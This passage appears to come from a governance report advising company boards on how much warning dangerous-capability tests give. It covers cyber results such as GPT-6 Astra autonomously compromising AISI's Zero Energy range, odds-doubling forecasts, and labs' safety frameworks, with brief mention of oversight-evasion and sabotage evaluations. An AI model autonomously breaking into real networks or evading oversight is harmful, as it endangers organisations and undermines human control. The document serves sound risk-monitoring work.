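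The index is rough. Some of its tests count a model's average success on a single attempt, while others count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts works. Epoch read some scores off published charts and rescaled others to allow for impossible tasks. The index also includes AISI's exercises and ranges, so it isn't independent confirmation of AISI's findings. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and an Anthropic test on digital contracts. Still, the gap is large enough that different choices would probably change its size but not remove it. Anthropic's own slope test on general ability also bent upwards at Mythos Preview.

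Epoch's analysis explains why GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, a result some commentators had pointed out in the debate over whether Mythos Preview was special. Some of those tests used an early Mythos Preview checkpoint that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. Others were so nearly saturated that the two models could hardly score differently.

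The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. Epoch counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations reported, and the number was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This looks like a leap in ability, but Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in free use of the model. Many more people were suddenly looking, with a lot more computing power, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on them. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. (Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program, so this is only partial support.)

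The most disappointing result came from curl, a widely used code library for transferring data, where Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the tools he had used before. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs, and several AI scanners had already checked it, so there may have been little left for any model to find. Epoch takes the result as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws before April. It concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits but less clearly an advance in finding flaws, where its main contribution may be fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws matter.

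This fits the picture of an attack held back by one weak step, in this case exploit writing, which stayed near zero until spring.

### Whether the break lasted

The best evidence from later in the year concerns two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The security company Irregular, which ran the evaluation with OpenAI, compares them on three sets of tests in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The hardest set, FrontierCyber, uses real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws.

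| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attack scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks, avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

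The long scenarios show a doubling, but the short tasks show almost nothing, because Sol was already near the maximum score on two groups of them and neither model improved much on the third.

Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were evidently off. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. People who design early-warning tests often count on a model passing the easy tasks some time before the hard ones, but these models did not improve in the order the experts expected.

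In December AISI reported on Zero Energy, a new range that took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no intentional route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Based on these samples, each model's true success rate is very likely above three-quarters.

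A jump from never to always in one generation is what a chart of releases would show if abilities appeared abruptly, but it doesn't settle how the ability grew. Zero Energy has a single goal, which a model either reaches or doesn't, and AISI had no earlier models' scores to plot when it first used the range. Sol was already completing about a quarter of Irregular's long scenarios, so it had some relevant ability, but nobody has published how far it got through Zero Energy.

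The pass rate also doesn't show that the models kept improving. It stayed at 100% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the median time per success fell from 42.6 to 15.4 hours and the median cost fell from $429 to $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several things that made the range easier than a real target. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and the network was small and had no real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, which may have removed a difficult stage. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation,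 but thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. AISI regards the result as a lower bound, since better tools, bigger budgets or a human guide could improve it.

Few boards will have a better-informed forecaster than AISI, so its surprise is evidence about how much warning tests can give. AISI had tracked these abilities since 2023, had seen the spring's results and had built the range to be hard. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* quotes the UK's AI minister, who said that nobody had expected a model to pass until the following year. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI had been raising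 its forecasts throughout 2026 and progress still exceeded them.

The jump in April was probably not a one-off. CyScenarioBench is the closest thing to a continuous series, because Irregular has confirmed to Epoch that different companies' scores on it are comparable. Gemini 3 Pro scored zero, Mythos Preview scored 29% in April, Claude Mythos 5 scored 37% in June and GPT-6 Astra scored 59% in September. If the old pace had resumed after April, scores would have risen slowly, but they rose by 22 points between June and September. The test has only ten scenarios, though, so a new model that happens to do well on one of them can score ten points higher.

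The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's judgment that "there is currently no evidence" that the acceleration will slow down. It is harder to tell how fast the ability is now growing, because the public series became least able to measure the speed of progress in the year when progress sped up. The narrow suite that gave the 8-month and 4.7-month doubling times had no exercises left that the best models reliably failed, and AISI can't place results from a new range on the old chart.

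## How much warning each view lets a board count on

AISI's surprise over Zero Energy suggests that a board shouldn't plan around an expert's guess at when a model will pass the next test. The board can instead estimate how long it would have after a first success, and how much of that time a surprise could use up. The inputs are rough, and the estimate depends heavily on which of the three views is right.

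### From the first success to the threshold

Suppose every model so far has failed all 50 tasks in a hacking test, and a company has set its threshold at 50%. A new model then solves one task, scoring 2%. Anthropic (2023) also used a 50% threshold in the first version of its safety policy, which planned to require stronger safeguards for any model that succeeded at half of a list of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help.

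A percentage can't keep growing at a constant rate, because it can't pass 100%, but odds can. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 2% score means odds of 1 to 49 and a 50% score means even odds. In the exam formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a steady rise in ability doubles a model's odds on a given task at regular intervals. If that interval is *D* months, the climb from 1/49 to 1 takes log₂(49), or about 5.6, doublings:

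time from 2% to 50% ≈ 5.6 × *D*

If *D* is two months, the company has about 11 months. If *D* is half a month, it has less than three.

Recent cyber results give some idea of realistic doubling times for the odds of success. On Irregular's long attack scenarios, the best score rose from 29% in April 2026 to 59% in September, so the odds doubled about every 2.7 months. The success rate at writing exploits for the Firefox browser rose from about 1% to 72% between two Anthropic models released two months apart, which is eight doublings of the odds, or roughly one a week.

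The company can't tell from a single score how fast the odds are growing. With tests every three months, its next score will be about 5.5% if *D* is two months and 57% if *D* is half a month. In the fast case, the company learns the speed only from a score that is already over the threshold.

A lower threshold also shortens the warning a lot. If the threshold is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the odds have to double only 3.6 times from a 2% score, so the warning falls from 11 months to about 7. The criminal in the earlier example, who breaks even when 12.5% of attacks succeed, would start after 5.6 months.

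Chance also makes the starting point uncertain. A model that fails all 50 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%, and at 6% it would be eight months from the threshold rather than eleven. With ten tries at each task, evaluators could expect to see a first success at a rate of 0.2%, which would add nearly seven months of notice if the odds were already doubling at the same pace when success was that rare.

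### What a jump and a testing gap use up

The 11 months apply only if every new model lands on the trend. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's cyber trend. A model that far ahead would use up seven of the 11 months in a single release, raising the score from 2% to 19% if *D* is two months.

The time between tests shortens the warning further. If a company tests every three months, a model could become able to solve its first task the day after a test, and the company would not find out until the next one.

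| What the board allows for | Time left, threshold at 50% | Time left, threshold at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The trend continues (*D* = 2 months) | 11.2 months | 7.2 months |
| One model is also seven months ahead of the trend | 4.2 months | 0.2 months |
| The company also tests only every three months | 1.2 months | −2.8 months |

The negative figure means that the model crosses the threshold nearly three months before the test that shows the first success.

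This is close to the worst case. The testing gap uses up six weeks on average, not three months, and most models don't arrive seven months early. But a lasting speed-up can shorten the warning by a similar amount. If *D* fell from two months to one just after the first success, the 11 months would shrink to 5.6, and a three-month testing gap would leave 2.6. General progress seems to have sped up like this when reasoning models arrived in 2024, so a board can't treat it as a remote possibility.

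### How long safeguards take

The 1.2 months left in the table are about 37 days. OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out that Astra met the Critical level to announcing that it did. A company that took as long to be sure would have less than two weeks for everything else.

Building safeguards takes far longer than that. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, a package of tighter security against theft and stronger filters against misuse, which the company was already preparing in September 2023. In notes from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described its teams as still building the filters, which check users' requests and the model's answers as they appear. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), all its models still operated under a weaker standard when the policy took effect on 14 May 2025, after nearly 20 months of preparation.

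The company might have moved faster if a model had needed the protections sooner, but even at three times the speed, the work would have taken more than six months. A second set of safeguards may be quicker because it can reuse parts of the first, but nobody has published figures on that.

A company can hold back a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, much more quickly than it can build safeguards. Holding a model back protects against misuse by customers but does little about theft of the model or about what staff and the model itself do inside the company. So a first success probably comes too late to start building safeguards, and is more useful as a signal to switch on existing protections.

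### The calculation under the abruptness view

If abilities appear abruptly, the trend gives no warning, because the odds don't rise beforehand and *D* can't be measured until it is too late. A company that tests every three months would find out about a new ability six weeks after it arrived on average, and three months after at worst. Repeating each task ten times wouldn't help, because there would be no small success rate to detect.

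The company can still limit how much its models change between tests. When GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition jumped, the odds of a right answer rose 46-fold while training compute rose about 13-fold. If that rise was even between the two model sizes, going from 2% to 50% took about 14 times the compute. A company that tested at every fourfold increase would have had at least one test partway up. No testing interval would catch a true step partway up, but this one would catch an ability that grows as steeply as GPT-3's addition. These figures come from only two model sizes, and nobody knows how accuracy changed between them.

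### A smooth score under the scoring view

On the scoring view, a board can start counting its warning time earlier by watching a smooth score. Suppose that each of the 50 tasks is an attack with 20 equally hard, independent steps. A 2% chance of completing the attack then means 82% success on each step, and a 50% chance means 97%. If the climb from 2% to 50% takes the same 11 months, the odds of success on a single step double every 4.3 months. At that rate, the model was getting half of the steps right about nine and a half months before its first complete attack.

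A board that treated 50% of steps as its first warning sign would have about 21 months of warning instead of 11. After a seven-month jump and a three-month testing gap, it would still have nearly 11 months, rather than five weeks.

But this works only if the board knows how the step score relates to harm. After getting half the steps right, the model takes 16 months to reach a 50% chance of completing a 10-step attack, and 25 months for a 40-step attack. The step score is the same in both cases, so miscounting the steps can put the forecast off by nine months. The date would also shift if errors cluster or a human does the hard steps.

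Even a score that rises smoothly gives a board warning only if there are earlier scores to compare it with. LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology skills, came out in July 2024. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. A board would have had almost no time to watch the score rise. The easiest remedy is to run each new test on several older models first, so that a new model's first score can be read as part of a trend.

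### A weak step under the consequence view

The earlier example of an attack with one weak step also applies to the consequence view. Nineteen steps each succeed 98% of the time. The last starts at 2%, and its odds of success double every two months.

The whole attack reaches a 50% success rate when the weak step reaches 73%, which takes about 14 months. Over that period the average step score rises only from 93% to 97%.

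Tracking the weak step gives 14 months of notice. Running the whole attack 50 times gives almost as much, since the first success would probably appear 13 months before the threshold. The main advantage of isolating the weak step is cost, because evaluators can repeat a single step far more often than a network attack that costs thousands of dollars a run. With a thousand tries, they could expect to see a success when the success rate is 0.1%, about 23 months before the threshold.

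That assumes the weak step improves at the usual pace. Anthropic knew in early 2026 that exploit writing was holding its models back, and then their odds of success doubled about once a week. At that rate, even testing with a thousand tries would have given less than three months' warning.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain the most explicit rule on how much a model could advance between tests. The rule measured progress in effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in training methods. A model trained with twice the compute and methods twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. In 2023, Anthropic described its approach as testing "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve".

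| Version of the policy | When a full assessment was due | Required distance from a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | Sixfold effective compute |
| October 2024 to early 2026 | After a fourfold rise, or six months of accumulated improvements | "Sufficiently far", with no number |
| July 2026 | No fixed interval in effective compute | No number |

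The 2023 numbers leave a small safety margin. If a model was exactly sixfold below a threshold at one test and the next test came after a fourfold increase, a 1.5-fold margin remained. How long that margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates a year of normal progress with a threefold rise in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, or ninefold in total. At that pace, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months and a 1.5-fold margin lasts a little over two. If progress ran twice as fast, as METR estimates it recently did at Anthropic, both times would halve.

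At a pace of ninefold a year, a seven-month jump equals about a 3.6-fold increase in effective compute. A new training method could easily produce a gain that the company's measure of effective compute missed, and the jump would then be more than twice the remaining margin.

Anthropic never showed that it had the sixfold buffer. In its October 2024 notes, it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that distance, because its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence. It considered the risk minimal "where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Anthropic therefore relied on the scoring view's assumption when deciding how much margin it needed. It then dropped the number from its policy, saying the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to set one.

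The longer testing interval has a better defence. Anthropic had missed its three-month deadline by three days, and it found that the short interval led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. With *D* at two months, the odds rise a further 2.8-fold in the three extra months between tests, so the board loses nothing by waiting if more careful testing raises the measured odds threefold.

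A six-month rule has a different weakness, because it covers more progress when progress speeds up. At the ninefold annual pace, effective compute grows threefold in six months, but if the pace doubles, it grows ninefold. A rule based on effective compute adjusts automatically, provided the company can measure effective compute. Anthropic used a time-based rule for improvements made after the main training run because it had no metric for them.

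The 2025 policy also sensibly required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

The current policy replaces these rules with Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic explains that it can't yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A report can describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so a director who relied on the reports alone could be using information seven months old. With *D* at two months, a score could rise from 2% to 19% in that time. In practice, Anthropic also publishes a system card with each new model. It has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses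 significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

The board also hears late, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate before sharing the decision with the board. Anthropic requires the board's explicit approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing its risks with those that other developers' models already create. But the board approves changes to the policy, so directors can ask for a testing interval or a margin whenever management proposes a revision.

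### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the idea of warning time used here. For each capability threshold, which the company calls a critical capability level, it sets a lower alert threshold. The alert should go off when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up enough that the "safety buffer is no longer adequate", the company may test more often or move the alert.

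The framework doesn't specify the size of the buffer, but the calculation shows what it would have to cover. A company that tests every three months, allows for a seven-month jump and needs one month to respond has to set its alert 11 months before the threshold. With *D* at two months and a 50% threshold, the alert would be one success in 50 tasks. If putting safeguards in place takes four months instead of one, the alert would have to be set at a success rate of about 0.8%, which a 50-task test would miss about two-thirds of the time.

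If capabilities can jump suddenly, a model could pass both the alert level and the critical level in the same release. Google DeepMind partly allows for this by using expert judgment as well as test scores, and by checking for material changes in ability after each round of post-training.

Google DeepMind may decide on some specific protections only when a model reaches the relevant capability level, because it can't always anticipate which ones will suit future models. Waiting is reasonable if test scores give a year of notice but risky if they give five weeks.

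### OpenAI and the EU code

OpenAI defines its High and Critical levels by what a model can already do. These definitions include no margin, so any margin has to come from how early the company tests and what result it treats as a warning. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes most company policies as similarly comparing evaluation results with thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks abilities that create new risks of severe harm. The Decoder reports that the company supplements automated tests with in-depth reviews. The score that triggers an in-depth review matters to directors because a model just below it may get no closer look. The Decoder also mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews save warning time if they are equally good, but they can delay the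 first sign of a dangerous ability if testers no longer have time to find out what a model can do at its best. OpenAI has since begun rewriting the framework, so a director there has good reason to ask what the new version will assume about progress between tests.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin should allow for gains in ability after the assessment. Each company decides how large the margin is and sets its own trigger points for lighter tests during development, based for example on time or training compute.

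A company could choose a margin of two months or two years and still comply, so a director would have to ask which one it had chosen. None of these documents shows whether a given margin would be enough for a jump like the one in April 2026.

### Tests during training

A company that tests only finished models learns of a jump after it has happened, possibly after staff have begun using the model. Directors can ask for dangerous-capability evaluations at fixed points during each large training run. On the abruptness view, these evaluations are the main way to shorten the delay, and on the other two views they add data points to a trend curve that usually has too few.

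Testing a model during training could bring a substantial benefit even if the test comes only halfway through. If scores rose with compute during training as steeply as GPT-3's addition scores did across model sizes, a model that scored 10% at the halfway point would score 24% when finished. In a three-month run, the company would have the halfway score six weeks before the end, and could pause training or get its safeguards ready.

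Half-trained models usually can't use tools yet, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests measuring their perplexity, a version of the loss, on scientific or technical text. This can give a signal before ordinary benchmarks work, but it has the same weaknesses as loss for forecasting. The Forum also says that methods for inferring a finished model's abilities from earlier copies aren't yet reliable. Because scores can swing between copies saved at nearby points in training, a single low score shouldn't reassure anyone.

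Testing also has to continue after the main run, because a later version of the same model can be stronger, as AISI found with Mythos Preview.

### Partial credit beside full success

For each important test, a director can ask to see the share of complete successes, the average partial credit and the number of attempts side by side. If partial credit is high but there are no complete successes, the testers should look for the weak step. If partial credit is rising from a low level, there is probably more time. If both scores are zero, the board can take reassurance from them under the scoring view but not under the abruptness view.

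The same table should list the token budget for each attempt. On its simulated networks, AISI allows models up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap on its narrow suite, and finds that performance would probably keep improving with more. A capped score is fine for measuring a trend, but to judge how close a model is to a threshold, the board needs a score from tests run with a budget that a serious attacker could afford.

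The Frontier Model Forum also recommends leaving room for better prompting and tools after release, or treating an assessment as valid only for a limited time. A director could ask for an expiry date on every finding that a model is below a threshold.

### Precursor tests

A precursor test measures a skill that a model will probably need before it can do the dangerous thing. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic used the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours as a precursor to automating AI research. When a model reached that point, still some way short of the full threshold, the company would aim to have its stronger security in place or nearly so, publish an update on its progress and begin testing for the full threshold.

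The current policy has no equivalent, but Anthropic suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research might be sensible. METR's review of the company's February 2026 risk report shows why they would help. METR criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR also found that a staff survey Anthropic had used as evidence revealed little about the level of risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

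Google DeepMind has introduced "tracked" levels below its critical levels, for weapons, including biological ones, and for a model's ability to evade oversight. It has none for hacking, the area with the longest public record of surprises.

Precursor tests can fail to warn of a dangerous ability. Experts may pick the wrong skill to test, so a model could fail the precursor test and still help with an attack. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an attacker might also combine two models that each lack a different skill. On the abruptness view, the precursor and the dangerous ability may arrive together. Using several precursors reduces the first two problems, and testing old models shows how long each precursor has come before the ability it is meant to predict.

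### Responses agreed in advance

Boards can save the most time by deciding beforehand how they will respond to each test result. This holds on all three views because it shortens the company's response time rather than lengthening the warning. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers specify a rise in scores or a period of time that triggers a full assessment, however far the model seems to be from a threshold. This protects against jumps because it doesn't rely on a correct estimate of that distance.

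A company can also agree on a response that doesn't require deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic has done. By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and it considered the assessments too subjective. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic judged that the model was below the threshold but published the report anyway.

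Companies can change their promises, though. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now commits to delays only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, such as when it has a clear lead, but can still pause in others. The Decoder reports that OpenAI can adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk doesn't rise. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do. A rival's release could therefore weaken a planned response during the warning period, and a board should decide in advance who would have to approve that change.

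The stronger the evidence, the more disruptive the response should be. A single success in 50 tasks may be luck, so it could trigger small steps that are easy to reverse, such as running ten times as many attempts, limiting internal access and delaying any wider release. After a second success, or a sharp rise in partial credit, the company could turn on safeguards it has already built and tested. If the only agreed response is to stop training, managers will have a strong incentive to ask for one more test, and in the worked example they have 37 days.
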